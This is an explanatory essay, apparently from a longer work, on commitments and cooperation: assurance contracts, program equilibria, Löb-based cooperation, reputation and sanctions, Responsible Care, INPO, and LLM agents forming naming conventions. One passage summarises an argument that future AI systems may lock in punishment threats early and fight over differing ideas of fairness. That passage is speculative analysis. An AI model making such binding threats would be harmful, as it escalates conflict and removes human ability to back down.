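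*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the same idea with a divorce. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is weakly dominant.

The contract depends on what Ben has signed, not on what he does on Saturday. If each neighbour instead promised "I'll dig if you do", both could keep their promises by staying at home. Some promises that depend on the other party's action can't both be kept. If two shops each advertise that they will charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid both problems by making each commitment depend on the other commitment instead of on the resulting action.

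Both refusing is also an equilibrium, since Anna gains nothing by signing if Ben won't. This matters if signing is a nuisance. If signing lowers her payoff by 0.1, she should sign only if she thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that Ben will, so the neighbours are in a stag hunt again, though a very easy one. They also still need someone to enforce the contract.

### How many people must sign

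In a larger group, the contract has to state how many signatures it needs to take effect. Suppose six owners share a bigger meadow. Digging costs an owner 3 and is worth 1 to every owner, including the one who digs. Nobody digs without a contract, although each owner would gain 3 if all six dug.

If all six owners must sign, an owner who refuses when the other five have signed gets 0 instead of 3. If anyone else has refused, signing changes nothing. Signing is therefore weakly dominant, as it was with two owners.

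Now suppose four signatures are enough and everyone who signs must dig. If exactly three others have signed, an owner gains 1 by signing. But if four others have signed, the owner gets 4 by staying out and only 2 by signing. In equilibrium, four owners can sign and get 1 each while the other two get 4 each, so every owner would rather be one of the two who don't sign.

| Signatures needed | Payoff to each signer | Payoff to each owner who stays out | Chance of success if each owner is 90% likely to sign |
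|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 89% |
| 6 | 3 | – | 53% |

(The payoffs assume that exactly the required number sign.)

The last column shows the weakness of requiring everyone to sign. If each owner has a one-in-ten chance of forgetting or taking offence, the contract fails almost half the time. An owner who knows that one refusal can block the contract may also demand special terms for signing.

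Requiring only four signatures would give the owners less reason to sign, though it looks much safer. If each of the others is 90 per cent likely to sign, an owner gains 1.76 more on average by staying out than by signing. If the owners can't settle who will stay out, each may leave the decision to chance. Signing and staying out are equally good when each of the others signs with a probability of 46 per cent, and if all the owners sign at that rate, the contract takes effect only 27 per cent of the time. With five signatures required, that probability is 83 per cent and the contract takes effect 74 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold therefore makes it harder for one person to block the agreement but tempts people to leave signing to others.

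### Assurance contracts and refund bonuses

An assurance contract is an agreement that takes effect only if enough people join. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident who works while the others don't loses 100 in wasted effort. If the others do work, a resident gets 900 by joining them and 950 by staying home. If the mayor starts work only when enough people have turned up, nobody risks losing the 100, but a resident can still gain 50 by staying home while enough others turn up. If the mayor starts only when everyone has turned up, that gain disappears too. However, a resident who expects somebody to refuse then has no reason to turn up.

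Tabarrok's solution is to pay the people who accepted a contract if it fails. In a dominant assurance contract, an entrepreneur offers to provide something for the whole group if at least *K* people accept. If they do, each of them pays a price *S*. If fewer accept, the entrepreneur pays each of them a bonus *F*.

*Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives an example in which a good is worth $100 to each person and the price is $80. Suppose the deal goes ahead only if everyone accepts, and those who accept get a $5 bonus if it fails. Someone who expects all the others to accept gains $20 by accepting, and someone who expects a refusal gains $5. Accepting is better in either case, so everyone accepts and the entrepreneur never has to pay the bonus. A third neighbour could similarly help Anna and Ben by promising 0.2 to anyone who signs when the other doesn't. Signing would then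 be worth the 0.1 it costs, however unlikely Anna thought Ben was to sign.

If *K* is smaller than the group, some people can again stay out and benefit for free. But expecting the contract to fail no longer leads people to refuse it, because they will want the bonus.

The scheme has had some success in the laboratory. Cato Unbound reports that it increased the provision of public goods in an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas. Tabarrok, who has since worked with them on further experiments, writes in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that refund bonuses work.

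Outside the laboratory, the entrepreneur may not know what the good is worth to each person. Tabarrok's 1998 paper analyses a case in which these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each person knows only their own. In a large group, the entrepreneur maximises profit by requiring about half the people to accept, and the contract then succeeds only about half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar reason to doubt that such contracts can raise much money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

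### Programs that read each other

Contracts usually need a court or some other enforcer. If Anna and Ben each have a program choose for them, the code can serve as the contract, as long as each program can read the other's code and nobody can replace either program afterwards.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz proposed a simple program for this, which compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. If both neighbours submit it, both get 4. If Ben submits anything else, Anna's program defects and he gets at most 2, so he has no reason to switch. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), McAfee had described the same program in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

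However, the two texts must match exactly. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't affect what the program does. Two people who had the same idea but wrote their programs separately would almost certainly get 2 each.

One way to repair this is to have each program look for a proof of what the other will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. No other program can exploit it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

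Two such programs will cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. Most people don't expect this. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, some 95 per cent guessed that both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both programs cooperate:

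1. If the statement had a short enough proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true.
2. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove step 1.
3. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof. (Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem that also keeps the proof short enough.)
4. Each program finds the proof, so both cooperate.

By the same reasoning, two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect both defect, even though their rule sounds kinder. Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could learn from these results. If two companies each have rules and a culture that make them cooperate once they know the other will, they could inspect each other and sign a joint statement that both will cooperate. Signing the statement could make it true, even though it would not be a contract.

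In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since checked much of this theory in Lean, a computer program that verifies proofs. They also studied programs that have only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the amount that emerged as more successful programs became more common.

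It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program as hard to interpret as a large neural network, but another program can run it instead. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without running a simulation, and all the others copy it. Against a program that always defects, it loses very little. In the meadow it would get 1.9 on average instead of 2, and the defector would get 2.15, far less than the 4 it could get by cooperating.

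With three players, each simulation can start two more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they all stop.

### Why there are too many possible agreements

Conditional commitments make other agreements possible besides equal digging. Kalai and colleagues proved that for any two-player game with finitely many choices, some set of conditional commitments can produce almost any result in equilibrium, provided it meets two conditions. The players must be able to reach the result together, if necessary by drawing lots, and it must give each of them at least as much as they could get if the other player tried to hold them to as little as possible. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can still choose to play the original game. Tennenholtz had already proved a similar theorem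 for programs, but without letting the players draw lots together.

Players can draw lots without trusting each other or anyone else. Suppose a job needs only one person. Anna and Ben each write 1 or 2 and seal it in an envelope, and they agree that Anna does the job if the numbers match and Ben does it if they don't. Either of them can make the odds even by picking a number at random, whatever the other writes.

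In the prisoner's dilemma, each neighbour can limit the other to 2, so the theorem covers any possible result that gives both at least 2. Suppose a contract requires Ben to dig every time and Anna to dig only 60 per cent of the time. Anna then averages 4.4 and Ben 2.4. Ben would still rather sign this than have no contract, so if it is the only one on offer, both signing is an equilibrium.

The theorem therefore shows that the neighbours can cooperate, but it doesn't determine the terms. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with a huge stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. Without talking, they would probably sign different contracts, but even non-binding talk should help them choose the same one.

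### One commitment for everyone, or one each

Climate negotiators must set terms for countries that differ in wealth and in how much they would gain. *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports an experiment comparing three ways to do this.

Schmidt and Ockenfels gave groups of four people at a Munich laboratory the chance to invest in a common project. Members differed in how much money they had and how much they gained from the project, but each did best by investing nothing. They first chose whether to join a negotiation, then had three minutes to make proposals. In the first version, each member set their own commitment, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. In the second, members had to agree unanimously on a separate commitment for each person, much as the Kyoto negotiators tried to do. In the third,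 each member proposed a single minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal applied to all who had joined. Each version was run with and without enforcement.

| What members negotiated | Joined the negotiation (with enforcement) | Investment with enforcement | Investment without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's own commitment | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| A separate figure for each, agreed by all | 88% | 48% | 34% |
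| One minimum for everyone | 82% | 83% | 52% |

(Investment is a percentage of the amount that would be best for the group.)

The single minimum works like the contract that Anna and Ben signed. Raising the lowest proposal raises what everyone must invest, and raising any other proposal changes nothing. So once enough people have joined, members have no reason to propose less than they would like everyone to invest.

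Groups that had to agree on a separate figure for each member struggled because there were too many possible agreements. Only 43 per cent of their negotiations succeeded, although the successful ones produced commitments averaging 87 per cent of the best level. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all the members alike, equal shares became the obvious choice, and investment was about the same under both kinds of common commitment (57 and 58 per cent).

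The results may not carry over to 192 countries, because the least willing country could lower the minimum to almost nothing. Schmidt and Ockenfels think it may be better to start with a few large economies and bring in others later.

The Paris Agreement relies instead on countries reviewing each other's pledges. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this with a game in which players set a group target, made pledges and then contributed. Review was more likely to affect the targets and pledges than the contributions, and any increase in contributions was fairly small.

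In earlier experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg had found that people cooperate much better to avoid a disaster if they know exactly how much effort will prevent it. Suppose a flood would cost each of six owners 10, and each unit of work costs 1. If they know that 12 units will prevent the flood and each has agreed to do two, an owner who does nothing saves 2 and loses 10. But if the amount needed is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20, an owner who does one unit less saves 1 and raises the chance of a flood by only 5 percentage points, an average loss of 0.5 to that owner. The six owners together lose 3 on average, which is more than the 1 saved, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

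### Commitment races

When several agreements are possible, each side may try to force the other to accept the one it likes best. Suppose Anna announces that she will sign only the contract that has her digging 60 per cent of the time, and that she can't change her mind. If Ben hears this before he has committed to anything, his best reply is to sign, because he gets 2.4 if he signs and 2 if he doesn't. But Ben could do the same to her. The table gives Anna's payoff when each can either insist on the terms that favour them or stay flexible, accepting the other's terms if the other insists and equal terms otherwise.

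| | Ben stays flexible | Ben insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna stays flexible** | 4 | 2.4 |
| **Anna insists** | 4.4 | 2 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same. If Anna and Ben each insist half the time, insisting and staying flexible both yield 3.2 on average, and they fail to agree a quarter of the time.

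*The Commitment Races problem*, a post about future AI systems, argues that agents who care only about consequences will want to commit themselves as early as possible, before they have thought carefully. This could lead to conflict even between agents who only want to protect themselves. In the post's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. Because they have slightly different ideas of what is fair, each sees the other as a bully and they go to war.

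One objection is that such capable systems would see the danger and wait. According to the post, they would all be better off waiting, but each still gains by committing before the others. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. The post argues that software can bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by changing its code, and may have less reason to worry about its reputation. These arguments are about what could happen, and the post leaves open how serious the problem is.

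The contract that Anna and Ben signed at the start is much less dangerous, because if either had refused to sign, they would simply have had no contract, and Anna gains nothing by signing first. The danger comes from committing to refuse all other terms. A waiting period before such commitments became binding would give the neighbours time to back down, though each might wait for the other to do so.

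They could also agree on what to do if both insist. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposes research on changes to bargaining that would leave all parties better off. For example, Anna and Ben might agree to toss a coin between their two demands, which would give each an average of 3.4 instead of 2. But each would then do better by insisting whatever the other did, so both would always insist. Each would average 3.4, which is more than 3.2 but less than the 4 they could have had by signing the equal contract.

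## Reputation and penalties for breaking a commitment

Few people would go to court over a wet meadow, so Anna and Ben need another reason to keep the agreement they sign. If Ben breaks his word, Anna can refuse to work with him again or tell other people what he did. They can also agree on a penalty in advance. These measures only work if somebody notices the breach and is willing to act on it.

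### When the same people will meet again

Suppose the drain keeps silting up, so that Anna and Ben face the standard prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. They agree to dig every time, and each will stop for good if the other fails to turn up. If Anna stays at home once, she gains 1 that day (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 at every later job (2 instead of 4).

Let *δ* be how much the next job counts compared with the present one. It combines the chance that there will be another job with Anna's patience. If that chance is 50 per cent, and she values a future payoff at 80 per cent of the same payoff today, *δ* is 0.4. The job after that counts *δ*², the next one *δ*³, and so on, so her later losses add up to 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). She does at least as well by digging if

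2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1, which means *δ* ≥ 1/3.

Cooperation can therefore last if the next job counts at least one third as much as the present one. Ben's threat is believable because once he expects Anna to stay at home for good, he does better by staying at home too. But after a breach they would both gain by cooperating again, and if Anna expects this, she has less to lose by breaking the commitment. If Ben stays at home only once and then goes back to digging, the next job has to count at least half as much as the present one (*δ* ≥ 1/2).

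As in the earlier repeated game, Anna still has to trust Ben enough. If she thinks he will either keep the agreement or never dig at all, she needs to be at least 2(1 − *δ*)/(1 + *δ*) sure that he will keep it. She has to be certain when *δ* is one third, two-thirds sure when it is one half, as in the standard stag hunt, and 22 per cent sure when it is 0.8.

So far Ben has found out about each absence straight away. Suppose instead that they dig on different days at opposite ends of the meadow, and he discovers that Anna has been skipping jobs only after *n* of them. She gains 1 at each of those jobs and loses 2 at each later one. Digging is then worthwhile for her only if *δⁿ* is at least one third, which means the first job at which Ben retaliates must count at least a third as much as the present one.

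| Jobs before Ben finds out | *δ* must be at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

If Anna is perfectly patient, *δ* is just the chance of another job. The neighbours in the first row then expect one and a half jobs in all, and those in the last row expect about ten.

Ben might also miss some absences. If he notices each one with probability *d* and never learns of the others, *δ* must be at least 1/(1 + 2*d*). For example, if he notices only one in four, *δ* must be at least two thirds.

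He can also punish Anna for something that wasn't a breach, or was only a mistake. If each neighbour oversleeps one Saturday in twenty, on average one of them will miss a job within about the first ten, and a threat to stop helping for good would then end their cooperation. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) modelled repeated agreements in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*. When an agreement failed, players took revenge by defecting in the remaining rounds. If players could apologise by giving up enough of their payoff, agreements survived even frequent mistakes. In the meadow, Anna could take a day off, apologise and still gain if the apology took less than the 1 she gained by staying away. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* reports that when apologising takes too little of the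 payoff, exploiters can take over and cooperation falls.

### When other people hear about it

Even if Anna never works with Ben again, she may still have to live among people who know him. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) studies how a community can enforce cooperation between members who seldom meet the same partner twice.

A village might sustain cooperation even if no one knows how anyone else has behaved in the past. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone whose partner defects then defects against their next partner, who does the same to the next. A single defection eventually ruins cooperation for the whole village, including the person who started it, so everyone has a reason not to start. But one villager who defects for no good reason can ruin it too. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, argue that any large population is likely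 to contain a few such people, and that the threat of spreading defection can't sustain cooperation when they are present.

Kandori proved that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. For example, a villager might lose good standing by failing to help someone in good standing, and regain it by helping a few times. People can then punish a cheat they have never met, as long as the cheat's label is visible and correct.

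Heller and Mohlin modelled people who see only a few of a new partner's past choices, including a small number who don't respond to incentives. They found that the outcome depends largely on whether defection is more tempting against a cooperator or a defector. In the standard dilemma, Anna gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and 2 by defecting against a defector. When defection is more tempting against a defector, as it is here, cooperation can last if everyone cooperates with partners who have no known defections and defects against partners with two or more. Partners with one known defection are sometimes treated as cooperators and sometimes as defectors.

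If a lone defector gets 7 instead of 5, defecting against a cooperator gains 3, so the incentive to defect is strongest against people who are likely to cooperate. People would then treat someone with a bad record better than someone with a good one, and in Heller and Mohlin's main model the only equilibrium that remains is for everyone to defect.

People can get a bad record for refusing to be exploited. More information doesn't necessarily solve this problem, but showing people only how a partner treated those who cooperated does. Heller and Mohlin show that cooperation can then last in any prisoner's dilemma.

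### Judging people only on what they committed to

If Anna refuses to dig with a known cheat, the other villagers have to decide whether to think worse of her. In one family of earlier models, every defection damages the defector's reputation, so people who defect only to protect themselves from cheats look like cheats too. More forgiving models excuse a defection against someone with a bad reputation. But observers may disagree about who has a bad reputation, in which case some will accept Anna's excuse and others won't.

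Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, propose a simpler test, which is whether the two people had committed to cooperate. They define a joint commitment as an exchange of promises that counts only if both sides make one. Each round of their model has three steps:

1. Two players meet, and each decides whether to offer a commitment. If both do, the commitment becomes public and each pays a cost for it.
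2. Each player cooperates or defects. Cooperating costs the player 1 and gives the partner a benefit *b*.
3. Everyone else judges what they did, but only if they had committed. Cooperation then earns a good reputation and defection a bad one. If there was no commitment, nobody's reputation changes.

A player can follow one of nine strategies, which combine three rules for offering a commitment (to everyone, to no one, or only to partners with a good reputation) with three rules for cooperating (always, never, or only within a commitment).

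| | Never cooperates | Cooperates only within a commitment | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never commits** | Defector | Defector in practice | Unconditional cooperator |
| **Commits if the partner has a good reputation** | Observant faker | Observant upholder | Observant cooperator |
| **Always commits** | Naive faker | Naive upholder | Naive cooperator |

Suppose *b* is 5.5 and committing lowers each player's payoff by 1. Two players who commit and cooperate get 3.5 each. If one cheats, the cheat gets 4.5 and the victim loses 2. Without a commitment, two upholders both defect and get nothing. Suppose also that observers mistake cooperation for defection, or the reverse, 1 per cent of the time. Then about 99 per cent of people trust an upholder and about 1 per cent trust a faker. Two observant upholders therefore trust each other about 98 per cent of the time, while a faker seldom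 finds an observant upholder willing to commit.

Krellner and Han simulated 100 players who tended to copy whoever was earning more and occasionally switched strategy at random. All began as defectors who never committed. With a 1 per cent error rate, the population came to cooperate more than 70 per cent of the time in almost all cases where the benefit of cooperation exceeded the combined costs of cooperating and committing. Observant upholders were usually the most common type, though some naive players and a few observant fakers also survived.

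Cooperation fell when the benefit was very large compared with the cost of committing. This happened because observant upholders sometimes turn away an honest partner by mistake, and they lose more by doing so when the benefit is larger (7.5 when *b* is 9.5, compared with 3.5 when *b* is 5.5). Naive upholders never turn anyone away, so a larger benefit helps them to spread. When Krellner and Han calculated what would happen if new strategies appeared only rarely, a single naive upholder took over a population of observant ones 3.5 per cent of the time with the smaller benefit and 7 per cent with the larger one, compared with 1 per cent by luck alone. But naive upholders are easy to exploit, and a single observant faker could take over a population of them about 87 per cent of the time. Fakers therefore become more common as the benefit grows. Krellner and Han suggest that people might do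 well to spend more on important commitments, as with an extravagant wedding, but players in the model couldn't choose how much to spend.

The model assumes that everyone always knows who has committed, which is more reasonable for a wedding than for a private conversation. If Ben can deny that he agreed to anything, or say that he only promised to try, observers will again disagree about whether he did wrong. Krellner and Han acknowledge that cooperation might fall if people made errors about commitments or saw only some of what others did, but they didn't test either case. They also note that players whom nobody trusts may never get a chance to redeem themselves.

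Another limitation is that the model's penalty for refusing to commit, losing the partner's cooperation, may not apply in larger groups. If six people own a meadow and one refuses to commit to draining it, that person still gets a drier field when the others dig, and refusing doesn't harm their reputation under this rule.

### Agreeing on compensation

Reputation is little use to Anna if Ben is about to leave the village. She might instead ask him to agree beforehand that whoever breaks the commitment will compensate the other.

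*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models such agreements among players who meet only once. A proposer pays to arrange the agreement and refuses to play with anyone who turns it down, as defectors do. Fake committers accept, defect and pay the compensation. Free riders cooperate if somebody else arranges an agreement but never arrange one themselves. Some players always cooperate.

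With the meadow's payoffs, any compensation above 1 is enough to make Ben dig once he has accepted, as with the earlier penalty *f*. But proposers spread only if they also earn more than the other types. In a population split evenly between proposers and fake committers, proposers earn more if the compensation is above 1.5 plus three quarters of the cost of arranging the agreement. If that cost is 0.4, the compensation must be above 1.8, or above 3.6 if fake committers escape payment half the time.

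Raising the compensation doesn't help against free riders, because they keep every agreement they accept. In an evenly split population, proposers do better than free riders only if arranging the agreement costs less than 4/3. When Han and colleagues let proposers insist on sharing that cost, the limit tripled, which raises it to 4 in the meadow example. Each party would then pay up to 2, which is everything they stood to gain by cooperating. However, *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil* finds that proposers sometimes need free riders' help to isolate defectors, because free riders cooperate when someone proposes an agreement.

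Han and colleagues also compared these agreements with punishment that nobody had agreed to. If agreements were cheap to arrange, they produced more cooperation, and punishers needed far harsher penalties to match them. If agreements were expensive, punishment worked better, because it also reached the free riders. One advantage of an agreement is that only people who have accepted it can incur the penalty, so nobody can use it against a bystander. (Some models of AI developers racing each other use the same principle, as Han (2022) explains in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*.)

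### Who pays to punish

Anna loses nothing by staying at home in retaliation, because she would rather stay at home than dig alone. In a group, the same response also hurts everyone who kept their word. Members therefore need a penalty that falls only on the offender, and someone has to make the effort to impose it.

In the earlier example of the six owners, a day's digging costs the digger 3 and is worth 1 to each owner. Suppose any owner can fine an absentee at a personal cost of 2, and the fine makes the absentee dig one more day than they otherwise would. The other five owners gain 5 between them, but the one who imposes the fine loses 2 and gains only 1. Each would prefer that someone else impose it, so enforcement becomes a new prisoner's dilemma like the one it was meant to solve. Economists call this second-order free riding, because people who do their share of the digging still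 leave the enforcement to others.

The owners could pay into an enforcement fund before anyone misbehaves. Han and colleagues note that such funds deal well with second-order free riding but leave members poorer on average, because they pay even when there is nobody to punish. Han (2021) found in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* that rewarding people who kept a commitment produced more cooperation than punishing those who broke it, if the fund's budget was large enough. Setting aside part of the budget to reward people for joining helped in both cases. This makes sense when membership is voluntary, since a fine discourages people from breaking a commitment but may also discourage them from making one.

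A fund that rewards commitment can also pay players who never cooperate. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) models a game in which players can commit, then walk away and take a modest safe payoff. This option led more players to commit, but most then left, and cooperation almost disappeared once committing had even a small cost. Rewarding only players who committed and then cooperated restored cooperation. When the reward went to everyone who had committed and not defected, some players committed, collected it and walked away. This looser rule could still leave the population better off if the payoff for walking away was high enough and the budget was small.

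In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied farmers, herders and fishers who had managed shared resources for generations, and found that they typically enforced their own rules with graduated sanctions. A first or minor offence brought a small penalty, and serious or repeated offences brought larger ones, up to exclusion. In some Japanese villages, the guards of the common land could demand cash and saké from anyone they caught, which gave them a personal incentive to catch offenders.

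A small first penalty can be useful even when it is less than the gain from breaking the commitment. If Anna gains 1 by staying at home, a fine of 0.2 won't stop her, but she learns from it that somebody noticed and that the next fine will be higher. The other owners see that she was penalised, which matters to people who cooperate only if they think others will. A small fine also avoids driving out someone who overslept. The drawback is that everyone can break the commitment once with only a small penalty, which is tolerable for a missed day's digging but not for an offence that does irreparable harm the first time.

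### Responsible Care

Companies have tried to enforce commitments on each other both with and without penalties. The best-known attempt without penalties is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how it began. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Except for people who lived near a plant, the public didn't distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, therefore made all its members adopt a common code.

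The code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it didn't limit how much pollution a company could emit. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the code, and a board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limits how far companies can punish each other.

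Some scholars expected the programme to work anyway, because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, companies would come to share new values, and those good at reducing pollution would teach the others. Sceptics expected poor performers to join for the good reputation and do little to earn it.

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined were dirtier than comparable companies that didn't, and then improved more slowly.

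That last result may overstate the case against the programme. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. But King and Lenox found no evidence in any of their tests that joining made companies improve faster. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after the programme began, perhaps because it drew attention to them.

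The theory above suggests why the commitment had so little effect. Krellner and Han's rule depends on observers knowing who broke a commitment and avoiding that person in future. Outsiders could seldom tell whether a company had broken this commitment, since a company could satisfy the code with almost any amount of pollution. The public also blamed the whole industry for each accident, so a careless company suffered only part of the reputational damage it caused.

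In 2005 the programme began to require certification by outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that the requirement had no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant average effect on accidents either. So adding outside audits was apparently not enough. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) that its members have reduced greenhouse gas emissions relative to output by 14 per cent since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, this figure doesn't show how much the programme contributed.

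### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies faced a similar problem after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they realised that one operator's mistake could put all of them out of business. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, known as INPO, to inspect one another's plants. Like the chemical association, it had no legal authority over its members, as the US government's audit office noted in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991). But the companies had given it, in the words of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, "ample authority to bring pressure for change on individual members". (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator.)

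That pressure increases in steps, much like Ostrom's graduated sanctions. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO sends in experienced inspectors with staff from other companies and keeps their reports confidential. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, which may lead to a change of executives or even a shutdown. A poor rating can also raise the company's insurance premiums. Some members resisted in the first five years, and the industry responded by giving INPO more authority.

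The regulator backs up these penalties. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. This arrangement also reduces the problem of who takes on the burden of punishing. Insurers charge more for badly run plants because it is in their interest, and the regulator is already paid to act, so no company has to punish a rival by itself.

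INPO's members seem to have kept their commitment better. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) writes that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO and that the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since INPO was founded. The NRC's chair told Camacho that INPO's inspections were far more intrusive than the NRC's own. But because every operator joined, nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which must explain some of the improvement.

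The two industries differ in more than their penalties. King and Lenox point out that there were fewer nuclear operators and that regulation reduced the competition between them, so each had less to gain by cutting corners. In a presentation for CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, former INPO head James Ellis adds a shared crisis, a strong leader from within the industry and an ultimatum that made membership compulsory in practice.

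It is not yet clear whether the arrangement will extend to new companies. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Several of the others say they may join later, and one, Aalo Atomics, says it is too early to commit before it knows how the NRC will oversee small reactors. Most of the new developers have never built a reactor, so they haven't seen the gains in reliability that older members credit to INPO. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, which its chair has justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

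## Cooperation, promises and norms among AI agents

Anna and Ben might each leave their decisions about the meadow to an AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf. Many of these agents run on a large language model, which replies in text to written instructions called a prompt. Researchers have had language models play many of the games described above against copies of themselves and models from other companies.

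### Agreeing on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether models would form a convention without being asked to. Each group had 24 copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

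Groups of all four models came to use a single letter, as did groups of 200. The agents mostly repeated whatever had just worked. In a version with two names, a Llama-3.1 agent kept the name it had chosen 99 per cent of the time after a first match and switched 97 per cent of the time after a first failure.

The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. In a laboratory experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to overturn a naming convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent for Llama-3-70B to 67 per cent for Llama-2-70b. The share also depended on the name, and Llama-3.1 groups abandoned the name they favoured less without any committed agents.

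A naming convention is much easier to sustain than restraint. If Anna's agent expects Ben's to say Q, it gains 100 by saying Q and loses 50 by saying anything else, so it has no reason to deviate. With two names to choose from, it only needs to be slightly more than half sure that Ben's agent will use a name for that name to be the better choice. An agent that repeats whatever worked last time will soon follow the convention. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same habit undermines cooperation, because an agent that gets 5 by staying at home while the other digs will stay at home again.

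*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) questions whether these conventions emerged from the interactions. When 14 models were asked whether the game reminded them of anything in social science, they recognised it and could say which moves were likely to succeed, so they may have learned how to play from their training texts. This weakens the claim that the conventions arose spontaneously, but the groups still agreed, and 24 agents would not know which letter to use just from knowing the game.

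### Holding back when defection pays

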